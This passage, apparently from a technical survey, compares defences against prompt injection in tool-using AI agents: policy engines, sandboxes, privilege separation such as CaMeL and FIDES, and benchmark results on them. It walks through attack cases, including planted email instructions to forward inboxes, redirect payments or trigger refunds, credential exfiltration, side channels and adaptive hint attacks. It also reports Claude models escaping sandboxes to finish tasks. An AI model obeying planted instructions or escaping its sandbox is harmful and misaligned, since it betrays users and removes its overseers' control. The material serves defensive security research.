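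People can write fixed rules that apply to every task. A language model writes the rest. It bases the first policy on the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted content. After each tool call, the model may propose an update to the policy. It first decides, without seeing the tool's result, whether an update could be needed, and reads the result only if so.

Progent then has to find out whether the proposed update gives the agent new powers. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. The update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

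A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion if P′ allows even one call that P would block. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for such a call. If the new rule lowers the refund limit from $50 to $40, the solver finds none, and Progent applies the update automatically. If the new rule raises the limit to $500, a $51 refund is a counterexample, and the update needs approval. The agent's powers therefore can't grow unless a person, or a setting that a person has chosen, approves.

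Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack. The agent therefore needs permission to read mail and post messages, and granting it is an expansion of the agent's policy. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, Progent narrows the rule to messages for that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction leads the model that writes the policy to add permission to send email, that change would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse. In their AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions.

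On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left utility about the same. In that test, Progent accepted every policy expansion, to simulate a careless user. With only the first policy and no updates, the rate was 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

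Progent also reduced the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4, which was already hard to attack, from 6.8% to 0.5%. Three attacks aimed at the model that writes the policy raised the success rate only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues independently found a large reduction with a smaller model.

Shi and colleagues left out two of AgentDojo's attacks, which try to make the agent book one legitimate hotel instead of another. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it without planting instructions. That's reasonable, but it means the 1.0% figure excludes attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, which Shi and colleagues don't claim Progent can stop.

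A poor policy also weakens the protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong, and that planted text could cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver detects any loosening, but it can't determine whether the approver should accept it.

Another problem for the shop is that Progent assumes the user is honest. If the language model wrote its policy from a fraudster's email, it might well allow the refund he asks for. Staff should therefore write fixed rules that forbid anything above the shop's limits, and the model can write narrower permissions for each email within those rules. When a customer complains only about a lamp, a policy that allows a refund for the lamp alone would also stop the model from refunding the chairs by mistake. Progent's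 conditions cover only the arguments of the current call, so the shop would have to enforce its daily cap in the refund function.

### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex, and Lockdown Mode

Agents that write and run code need a sandbox more than support-desk agents do, because nobody can list in advance every command a coding agent might use. The main products differ in what they restrict.

| Product | Files | Network | Outside these limits |
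|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command sandbox | Commands can change files only in the project folder | Approved domains only | Built-in file tools, hooks and MCP servers |
| Claude Cowork | Code can reach only the folders that the user or administrator makes available | Approved domains only | MCP servers on the user's computer |
| Codex on a user's computer | Commands can change files only in the workspace | Off by default | Web search and connected apps, which have their own settings |
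| ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode | Users can still upload files | Stored copies of web pages only | Codex, and apps that a company's administrator has enabled |

Anthropic notes that when Claude Code's sandbox covers only commands, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the user's computer. MCP servers are programs that connect an agent to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Hooks are scripts that run automatically at set points in Claude Code's work. To isolate both, a user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

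Sandboxes also reduce interruptions, since an agent that can't do much harm needs less supervision. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced Claude Code's requests for permission by 84%. This is the only measured effect that either company gives for these products' limits, and it doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic work in such a case. The shop faces the same problem when a customer is dishonest, because the harmful request also comes from the user.

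OpenAI's cloud version of Codex removes secrets from the environment before the agent starts work. For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) sets rules that users can't override. These rules allow common read-only commands, block some websites, and require approval for unfamiliar websites. Setting rules centrally prevents a hurried employee from switching the sandbox off.

Lockdown Mode applies similar limits to ChatGPT. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts that June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). The mode switches off ChatGPT's agent mode, its research tool and its ability to download files, and replaces live web browsing with stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It closes most of the outward channels in Willison's lethal trifecta, but ChatGPT can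 still access private data and read untrusted content.

OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and that data can still leak through enabled apps. The page rates an app's write actions as riskier than its read actions, and advises against any write action whose results an attacker might see. The calendar event in the Gemini attack was such a result. OpenAI has published no figures on how many attacks Lockdown Mode prevents.

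### Permitted tools and allowed addresses

An attacker can do harm through a tool the agent is permitted to use. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay the company named on a bill. A planted message makes the agent pay the same amount with the same tool, but to a different account. A rule that checks only the tool's name would allow this payment.

ToolFence records where each important argument may come from, so the recipient of a payment has to come from the bill that the user named. It also limits how often the agent can use a permission, so the agent can't repeat a payment. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0% and lowered utility by two percentage points.

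The shop gets much the same protection against a changed recipient by leaving the recipient field out of the refund function. Neither design stops a customer from getting a refund by falsely claiming that a lamp is broken.

Allowlists fail in a similar way when an address offers more functions than the agent needs. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its allowlist included their address. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use that address to take a user's files, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic now regards an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available at that address. Its fix checks whose credentials a request carries as well as where the request is going.

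The shop's mail server is an entry of this kind. Permission to contact it would allow mail to anyone if the monitor didn't also check the recipient.

Settings can also be misleading. In Codex, one setting gives commands network access and another applies the list of allowed domains. OpenAI warns that if only the first is on, commands can reach any address. A user who has written a list of domains might not notice that it isn't being enforced.

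### Isolation that is weaker than it looks

An agent can break out of a sandbox even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. The company says more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, so a sandbox that contained an older model may not contain a newer one.

In Anthropic's products, established sandboxing software held up, while parts the company built itself, such as the allowlist software that let files out of Claude Cowork, had flaws. The shop should therefore use established software for its sandbox and test its own monitor and refund function most thoroughly.

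Isolation can also hide what an agent is doing. Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and the security software on a company's computers can't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't provide live monitoring.

### Testing the boundary from inside

To check its isolation, the shop should run an ordinary script in the same environment and with the same permissions as the agent. Asking the agent whether it can reach the internet is not a test, because it may guess, or may decline to try. The script should make harmless attempts to do what the policy forbids:

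- contact a web server that the shop owns but has left off the allowlist;
- read a dummy secret in a folder that the agent shouldn't see, and write a file there;
- search the environment for passwords and keys;
- change the monitor's policy file;
- open a second test customer's order, use an expired token, and request a $51 refund.

Every attempt should fail, and the shop should also confirm this from outside. If its web server logged a visit, the request got out, even if the script received an error message. The script should also try a few permitted actions that should succeed, such as opening the first test customer's order. Otherwise, the shop could mistake a broken network cable for effective isolation.

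The shop should repeat the attempts through every route the agent has, since a sandbox for commands may not cover file tools or MCP servers. Codex includes a command for such tests, which runs any other command inside its sandbox. OpenAI warns that the Linux sandbox may not work in some containers, so a successful test on a developer's laptop doesn't show that the sandbox works on the live server. The shop also needs to rerun the script after each update or settings change.

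Someone should go through the functions available at each address on the allowlist and try the ones the agent doesn't need. OpenAI describes Codex's check on website names as a best effort, and recommends a second limit at a lower level of the network if an attacker might interfere with name lookups.

These tests are necessary even after a careful review of the design. Jing found four defects in the system described above, all by running tests rather than reviewing the design. One defect had made the system stricter than intended, so it didn't show up in the overall attack success rate.

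Jing's tests also included deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file or a log the system couldn't write to. The shop can remove the policy file on a test system and ask for a refund. If the refund goes through, the monitor allows actions when its policy file is missing.

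## Keeping untrusted content from deciding actions

The shop's monitor can stop a $500 refund, but a planted sentence can still determine whether the agent pays out $40 or nothing, since both are within the monitor's limits. Privilege separation is meant to remove that influence by splitting the system so that the part that reads untrusted content cannot take consequential actions. The part that acts usually still needs some information from an email, and the designs differ mainly in how much they give it.

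### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two language models. A privileged model takes instructions from the trusted user and can call tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary software controller carries out the tool calls and stores the quarantined model's answers in variables. The privileged model can refer to those variables by name but cannot read their contents.

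Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email as `VAR1` and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as `VAR2`, and the privileged model tells it to display `VAR2`. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. Willison allows one exception, which is that the controller may pass an answer to the privileged model after checking that it belongs to a fixed set of categories, such as "complaint" or "question".

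The pattern suits an assistant that summarises or files its owner's mail, but Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single bug that exposes the privileged model to untrusted text defeats it. A summary can also trick the user directly. In Willison's hypothetical example, it asks her to paste scrambled text into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey, but the text contains her private data.

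### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can be reliably safe with current language models. They describe six designs that each make an agent more secure but unable to do some tasks. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action.

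| Pattern | How it works | A use it suits | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions. It never reads the results. | A help desk that links customers to their last order or the password page | Get the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. The software allows no others. | Emailing today's calendar to one's boss | Change the text of the email |
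| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A further step combines the answers. | Finding this month's invoices in a folder | Get his own document misclassified |
| Dual model | A privileged model plans and acts. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and returns variables that the first model can't open. | Summarising mail or drafting replies | Falsify a summary or an extracted value |
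| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models. Ordinary software then runs it. | Tasks in which one step needs the result of another | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The model turns the user's message into a query. The software deletes the message before the model writes its answer from the results. | Quoting car prices to customers who may try to talk the model into a discount | Influence the query |

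An attacker can still exploit a fixed plan if its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits in advance to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text can't add a third command, but it can still cause the assistant to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

One of their case studies is a furniture retailer's support chatbot, which is similar to the shop's agent. They first consider a classifier that rejects messages unrelated to furniture. An attacker can get past it by combining a furniture question and a forbidden one, because the classifier makes a single decision about the whole message. A stricter version compares each message with a list of permitted requests and carries out the closest match. It refuses legitimate requests that nobody foresaw, but everything on the list is presumably safe to carry out.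 When a model is needed to summarise or format a result, they recommend context minimisation, so that the customer's words can't affect the wording of the reply.

Those two patterns suit the retailer because the customer may be the attacker. In the other four patterns, the plan comes from the user's request, so a dishonest user can ask for a harmful plan.

### CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in the dual-model pattern and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) explains the gap with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and a planted line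 in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, so that the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the trusted request into a program written in a restricted version of Python. It doesn't see any untrusted data.
2. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and the program can require an answer of a particular type, such as an email address.
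3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. It keeps track of which values came from which others.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It can then make the call, refuse it or ask the user.

Bob's address came from the notes, so a policy that allows only trusted recipients blocks the email unless the address is already on a trusted list or the user approves it. Progent's rules check an argument's value but don't record where that value came from.

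### A planted refund instruction

CaMeL treats whoever makes the request as trusted, so the shop can't use a customer's email as the request. The shop could instead give logged-in customers a form on its website, with choices such as "Where is my order?" and "Something arrived damaged". Each choice would submit a request that the shop's staff wrote in advance.

Suppose a fraudster chooses "Where is my order?" and hides an instruction in his message to refund the lamp he is waiting for. The privileged model sees only the staff's request, which is to answer a delivery question about order 4711. It writes a program like this:

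```
email = get_email()
question = quarantined_model("What does the customer ask about delivery?", email)
date = get_order(4711).delivery_date
reply = quarantined_model("Answer the question with this date", question, date)
send_reply(to=account_address, body=reply)
```

The quarantined model reads the hidden instruction on the second line and may well follow it. But it can only return text, so the worst it can do is store "refund the lamp" as the customer's question. The program has no line that issues refunds, and the email can't add one. The attack therefore fails without relying on the policy check, although the fraudster may receive an odd reply.

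The policy check matters if the program handles secrets. Suppose the program passed the whole order record to the quarantined model, including a staff note that the customer may be a fraudster. The hidden instruction could then get the model to copy the note into the reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally describes this kind of leak. In its model of a dual-model agent, an injection can't add a tool call, but the quarantined model can quote private notes in a reply that the plan then sends. With CaMeL's tags, the reply inherits the note's restriction to staff, so a suitable policy stops the interpreter from sending it to the customer.

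### A refund detail that the email has to supply

Now suppose an honest customer chooses "Something arrived damaged" and writes that her lamp came broken. The staff's request for such cases is to find out which item is damaged and refund it. The program has to take that detail from her email:

```
email = get_email()
item = quarantined_model("Which item arrived damaged?", email, choices=items_in_order)
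issue_refund(order=4711, item=item)
```

The interpreter tags `item` as coming from the email, and the shop must decide how its policy treats that value. If the policy requires every argument of a refund to be trusted, all these refunds go to staff and the agent saves them little work. If the policy accepts any item in the customer's own order, she gets her refund at once. The email still can't change the order number, the price or the card, and it can't add a second refund.

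CaMeL can establish that a value came from the email, but its guarantee doesn't cover whether the value is true. A fraudster whose lamp arrived intact can write the same sentence as the honest customer, and CaMeL will run the same program, attach the same tags and pay him. A third party can also corrupt an honest complaint. If the customer attaches a seller's invoice with a hidden line that names the chairs as the damaged item, the quarantined model may extract "chairs" instead of "lamp", and the tags will again look normal.

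CaMeL's protection also depends on someone writing good policies and keeping them up to date, which its developers list as a limitation. Willison calls it the first mitigation he has seen that claims strong guarantees, but he is nervous about users having to think about policies. After two decades in application security, he still finds such policies hard to get right.

CaMeL causes a moderate loss of utility and a moderate increase in computation, at least with a strong model. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the developers' results, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. An earlier version of the CaMeL paper reported 67%. The 77% result used OpenAI's o3, which was released after that first version, so the better model probably explains at least part of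 the increase.

The choice of model matters. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, ran CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash and put the original paper's figure for that comparison at only about 35%. Writing a correct program without seeing the data is evidently much harder for some models than for others. The quarantined model has an easier job, so it can be smaller. A company could run it on its own computers, and then the provider of the privileged model would never receive the customers' emails.

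### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft. The model chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, so FIDES doesn't need a complete program at the start. FIDES labels every message, tool result and argument as the agent runs.

The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES combines their labels with an operation written ⊔:

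T ⊔ U = U

S₁ ⊔ S₂ = S₁ ∩ S₂

The first line means that the result is untrusted if either part is. In the second, S₁ and S₂ are the sets of permitted readers, and only people who may read both parts may read the result. At the shop, the labels might look like this:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's email | Untrusted | Customer and staff |
| A staff note on her account | Trusted | Staff |
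| A reply based on both | Untrusted | Staff |

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call, and Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. Under the first, the agent may take a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. Under the second, it may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader, so the reply in the table can't go to the customer. The second policy limits what an injection can leak but doesn't prevent the injection.

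### What the agent may do after reading untrusted data

In the simplest version of this method, the whole conversation has one label that combines the labels of everything in it. Once the model has read a stranger's email, the conversation is untrusted, so the first policy blocks every later consequential action. The agent can still use harmless tools and answer the user. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, but the shop's user is a stranger, so the shop would have to check replies too.

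FIDES avoids most of this restriction by hiding data. If part of a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only its name. Trusted parts of the same result stay visible. The model then has three ways to use the hidden part:

- It can pass the variable to a tool. A policy might accept untrusted text in the body of a message but require a trusted recipient.
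- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable. The answer goes into another variable.
- It can open the variable and read it. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, which may rule out later actions.

Some decisions depend on the hidden text. As a compromise, the agent can require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a fixed list. FIDES records this restriction in the label, so a policy can let the agent act after reading the answer. For example, an assistant can ask whether an email contains a meeting request. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them to the calendar in a variable.

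A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, but it may determine the shop's entire decision. If the agent asks whether the lamp arrived broken, a fraudster needs only a "yes". Twenty such answers can together distinguish about a million cases, but FIDES's rule for combining labels gives a conversation with twenty of them the same type label as a conversation with one. The shop would have to limit the number of questions separately.

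### What FIDES guarantees, and how it did in tests

Costa and colleagues show that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. This property requires that any sequence of steps the agent might carry out produces the same public data when run from two starting states that differ only in their secret data. Secrets therefore can't flow directly into anything an outsider can see.

The property doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose the agent sends an approval to customers whose accounts have no fraud warning and a holding message to the others. Neither message contains the warning, but a customer who gets the holding message can guess that there is one. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because a stricter guarantee would essentially stop the agent from writing anything public after it had read a secret.

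The guarantee rests on a proof that treats the model as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. It also requires correct labels and trustworthy system instructions, tool descriptions and user messages. At the shop, the user's messages are not trustworthy.

The FIDES evaluation used AgentDojo and GPT-4o, now an old model. In the table, a basic agent reads every tool result directly, and the last four columns give the share of legitimate tasks completed when there was no attack.

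| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, whichever agent they protected. FIDES recovered some of the utility lost to the checks. Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. Completing half the tasks is still a poor result for a support desk. A better model helps. With OpenAI's o1, the advantage of FIDES over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

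The zeros also depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's code recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, and Costa and colleagues removed them after reading the logs. The cases they removed across all agents included calls that the policy had blocked, Slack messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that only changed the wording of a text. They also left out the restricted answers because few AgentDojo tasks need them, so the results don't show how safe those answers are.

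### False summaries and side channels

CaMeL and FIDES protect actions, but people also act on the text these systems produce. Costa and colleagues note that an email can instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which FIDES will deliver. CaMeL's developers don't aim to prevent such attacks. At the shop, planted text could put a false promise in a reply to a customer. An employee reads a summary before approving a large refund, and planted text could also make that summary mention a photo of the damage that doesn't exist, so the employee would approve the refund for the attacker.

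Side channels let an attacker infer a secret from how a system behaves. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two that work against their own system. In one, the secret affects what the program does, as with the two messages about the fraud warning. In the other, the attacker triggers an error that reveals the secret. For example, if a program stops with an error only when an account has a fraud warning, a missing reply reveals the warning. The developers also discuss a channel based on timing, which their version mitigates.

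These leaks are usually small, but an attacker can repeat them, as in the ZombieAgent attack, which leaked data one character at a time. The shop can reduce the risk by keeping secrets such as fraud warnings out of programs that strangers can start.

### Labels that are wrong from the start

Labels help only if someone assigns them correctly when data enters the system. If the shop labels its whole order database as trusted, the customers' delivery notes count as trusted too. An honest user can cause the same error by pasting text from a malicious website into a request.

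Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. The shop should treat unlabeled data as untrusted, so that a forgotten label blocks a refund and someone notices.

The AgentDojo test couldn't reveal this kind of error. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field with the wrong label. In a real system, nobody has a complete list of the fields attackers will use.

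In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change his password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions but left the amounts visible as trusted data. The model decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, and it was what the user had asked for. But anyone who sends a payment chooses its amount, so a stranger could perhaps trigger the change by sending an unusual sum.

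### Tasks that consist of following untrusted instructions

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text, such as when a user asks an assistant to read a bill and pay it as instructed. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks are like this. FIDES deliberately blocks most of them, because it treats the conversation as untrusted once the model has read the file. Costa and colleagues report that the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads in 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks. An office assistant therefore loses much less from this kind of design than a payments assistant does.

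CaMeL and similar systems handle such tasks by asking the user to approve the action. But an attacker can also deceive the user, who may tire of being asked. Narisetty and colleagues call working out which of these tasks an agent can do securely the deepest open problem in this area.

Nearly every email to the shop is a task of this kind. The website form helps because it limits each email to the program the customer chose. If the shop has a model sort the emails instead, text planted in an email can determine which program is used.

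### Short hints between two agents

Newer designs are meant to lose less utility. Hu and colleagues observe that the latest models rarely obey short injections, and that attackers tend to need long, persuasive ones. Their Twin Agent design therefore lets untrusted text influence the acting model only through very short messages.

An Explore Agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions, while a Safe Agent acts without seeing the untrusted text. Before each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task. The hint can be short because the two agents already share most of the context. A detector checks each hint for injections, and the Safe Agent gets a reminder to treat hints as information rather than commands.

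| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents with no hints | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

In the software repair test, the agent had to fix a bug that a stranger reported, so without hints the Safe Agent didn't know what to fix. To save computing time, Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL three attempts at its program instead of the usual ten, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. The AgentDojo average also doesn't show a large loss in the Slack tasks, where utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7% while it rose in the other three settings.

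These attacks were all fixed in advance, so Hu and colleagues also tried an adaptive one on the repair agent. They used a language model to write persuasive hints and planted an instruction in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy such a hint word for word. The Explore Agent obeyed every time. The detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all tasks. When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded, so the earlier successes seem to be partly due to chance, but an attacker who can keep sending bug reports can try many times.

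Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended repair agent, and Hu and colleagues say it has no formal guarantee. Its main assumption fits software repair better than refunds, where a dishonest hint such as "Refund the lamp: arrived broken" is only 31 characters long and can be identical to an honest one.

### Checking origin and authority at the last moment

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call just before it runs. It looks for a recorded path from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect, and it determines whether the user's authenticated request authorises the call's effects. Model-written text can't widen what the request authorises. In tests on eight benchmarks with models from three families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. Utility fell by at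 most three percentage points.

That is a much smaller loss than FIDES had with GPT-4o, but the guarantee is narrower, covering only the data flows that PACE records. PACE's search for secrets recognises several encodings but misses a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. An adaptive attack failed on all 30 of its targets, but its true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

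Li and colleagues also distinguish the version they proved secure from the one they tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the other check finds it authorised, and it can run some repaired calls without rechecking them. The proof therefore doesn't fully apply to the version with the good utility figures.

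## Filters and architectural defences tested side by side

Most of the results so far come from separate tests with different models, attacks and tasks, so they can't show how much more an architectural control protects than a filter. Several studies from 2026 tested both kinds in one experiment, or had outsiders test an architectural design, and their results conflict. Architectural controls stopped most attacks when the agent had a fixed set of tools and predictable tasks, but on open-ended tasks they often stopped the agent from working. One study found no measurable gain in security from them for an agent that typed its own shell commands.

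### Ten defences on open-ended tasks

An agent asked to pay a bill can tell from the request alone that it has to read a file and then send money. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that such tasks favour defences that hold the agent to its first plan. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Costa and colleagues counted many more tasks that depend on what the agent reads, probably because they included tasks where only a detail, such as the payee, comes from the file.

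The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks from online shopping, everyday errands and the code-sharing site GitHub, and all of them require replanning. An average task takes 7.1 steps with 33 tools available, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Every task also includes a useful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so a defence can't do well by ignoring every instruction.

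Li and colleagues paired the tasks with attackers' goals to make 560 attacked cases, and tested ten defences against AgentDojo's standard attack text. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model (Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections).

| Defence | Type | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
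| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Filter | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Architectural | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Architectural | 0% | 0% | 0% |
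| Progent | Architectural | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Architectural | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL let no attacks through with any of the four models in the main test, but it also completed no tasks. It has to write its whole program before it reads anything, and these tasks can't be fully planned in advance. Tool Filter, an architectural control despite its name, picks the tools for a task at the start, and it usually left out some that the agent needed later. Progent can change its permissions during a task, but with so many tools, the model that writes its policies made mistakes that accumulated until Progent had blocked almost every useful tool.

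The filters did no better. Protect AI and PIGuard failed to distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones, so they blocked nearly all the work. Prompt Guard 2 did little harm when there was no attack. When it detected one, it discarded the whole tool result, including information the agent needed, and it still missed enough attacks that 27.2% succeeded.

DRIFT also starts with a plan, but it uses a model to check later departures from that plan. It reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 0.8% and kept a little over half of the agent's normal utility. No filter came close to that combination. Three of DRIFT's developers, Hao Li, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, also worked on AgentDyn, though they also helped develop PIGuard, which did badly.

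The ranking of defences depends on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DRIFT let 3.1% of attacks through and completed 33.3% of tasks. Spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text in the prompt, let 3.8% through and completed 58.3%. Spotlighting looks like the better choice against the fixed attack text used in this test, but it did very badly against the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

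Li and colleagues concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models, and say they were mainly testing utility. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user to confirm, which may have hurt designs that rely on the user's approval. They consider Meta SecAlign the most practical of the ten. It completed 55% of the tasks, while the Llama model it is based on completed only 10%. Training against injections is unlikely to explain that whole increase, so some other difference between the two set-ups probably helped.

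### Attacks that fail because the agent does nothing

An agent that gives up on its task rarely completes the attacker's task either, so a low attack success rate can be a sign that the agent is failing. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the logs of two architectural defences. They ran five fixed attack texts on all the tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, giving 7,545 attacked cases per model.

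The two defences were CaMeL and IPIGuard, which plans a network of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. The team also tested its own design, MetaPermit, in which a language model answers five set questions about each proposed tool call, such as whether its arguments fit the user's request. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision.

| Defence | Qwen3-235B: successful attacks | Qwen3-235B: tasks completed | MiniMax-M2.7: successful attacks | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks completed |
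|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 62.4% | 2.9% | 62.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.5% | 42.2% | 0.3% | 25.8% |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 42.0% | 0.9% | 30.3% |
| MetaPermit | 0% | 50.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |

When CaMeL ran with MiniMax-M2.7, both the attack and the user's task failed in 5,581 cases, or 74% of the total. In 4,706 of those, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls, typically after fetching a bill or some emails but before paying or replying. It stopped because the model had written valid programs that ended too early, not because of network errors.

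CaMeL's 0.3% is therefore weak evidence of protection with that model. The logs don't show that its protection fails when the program is complete, and the results with Qwen3-235B suggest that it holds. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with either model. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-235B, it completed about 67% of attacked cases, compared with 65% for the undefended agent, and reduced successful attacks from about 21% to 0.6%. On tasks that a capable model can plan in advance, the protection caused almost no loss of utility.

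Ma and colleagues suggest counting the cases in which the agent completes the task and the attack fails. By that measure, the undefended agent did better than any of the defences. It scored 61.5% with MiniMax-M2.7, compared with 53.9% for MetaPermit, and 50.9% with Qwen3-235B, compared with 50.1%. The measure treats an unfinished task and a successful attack as equally bad. The shop would much rather leave ten emails for its staff than send one customer's address to a stranger, so it needs separate rates for task completion and successful attacks.

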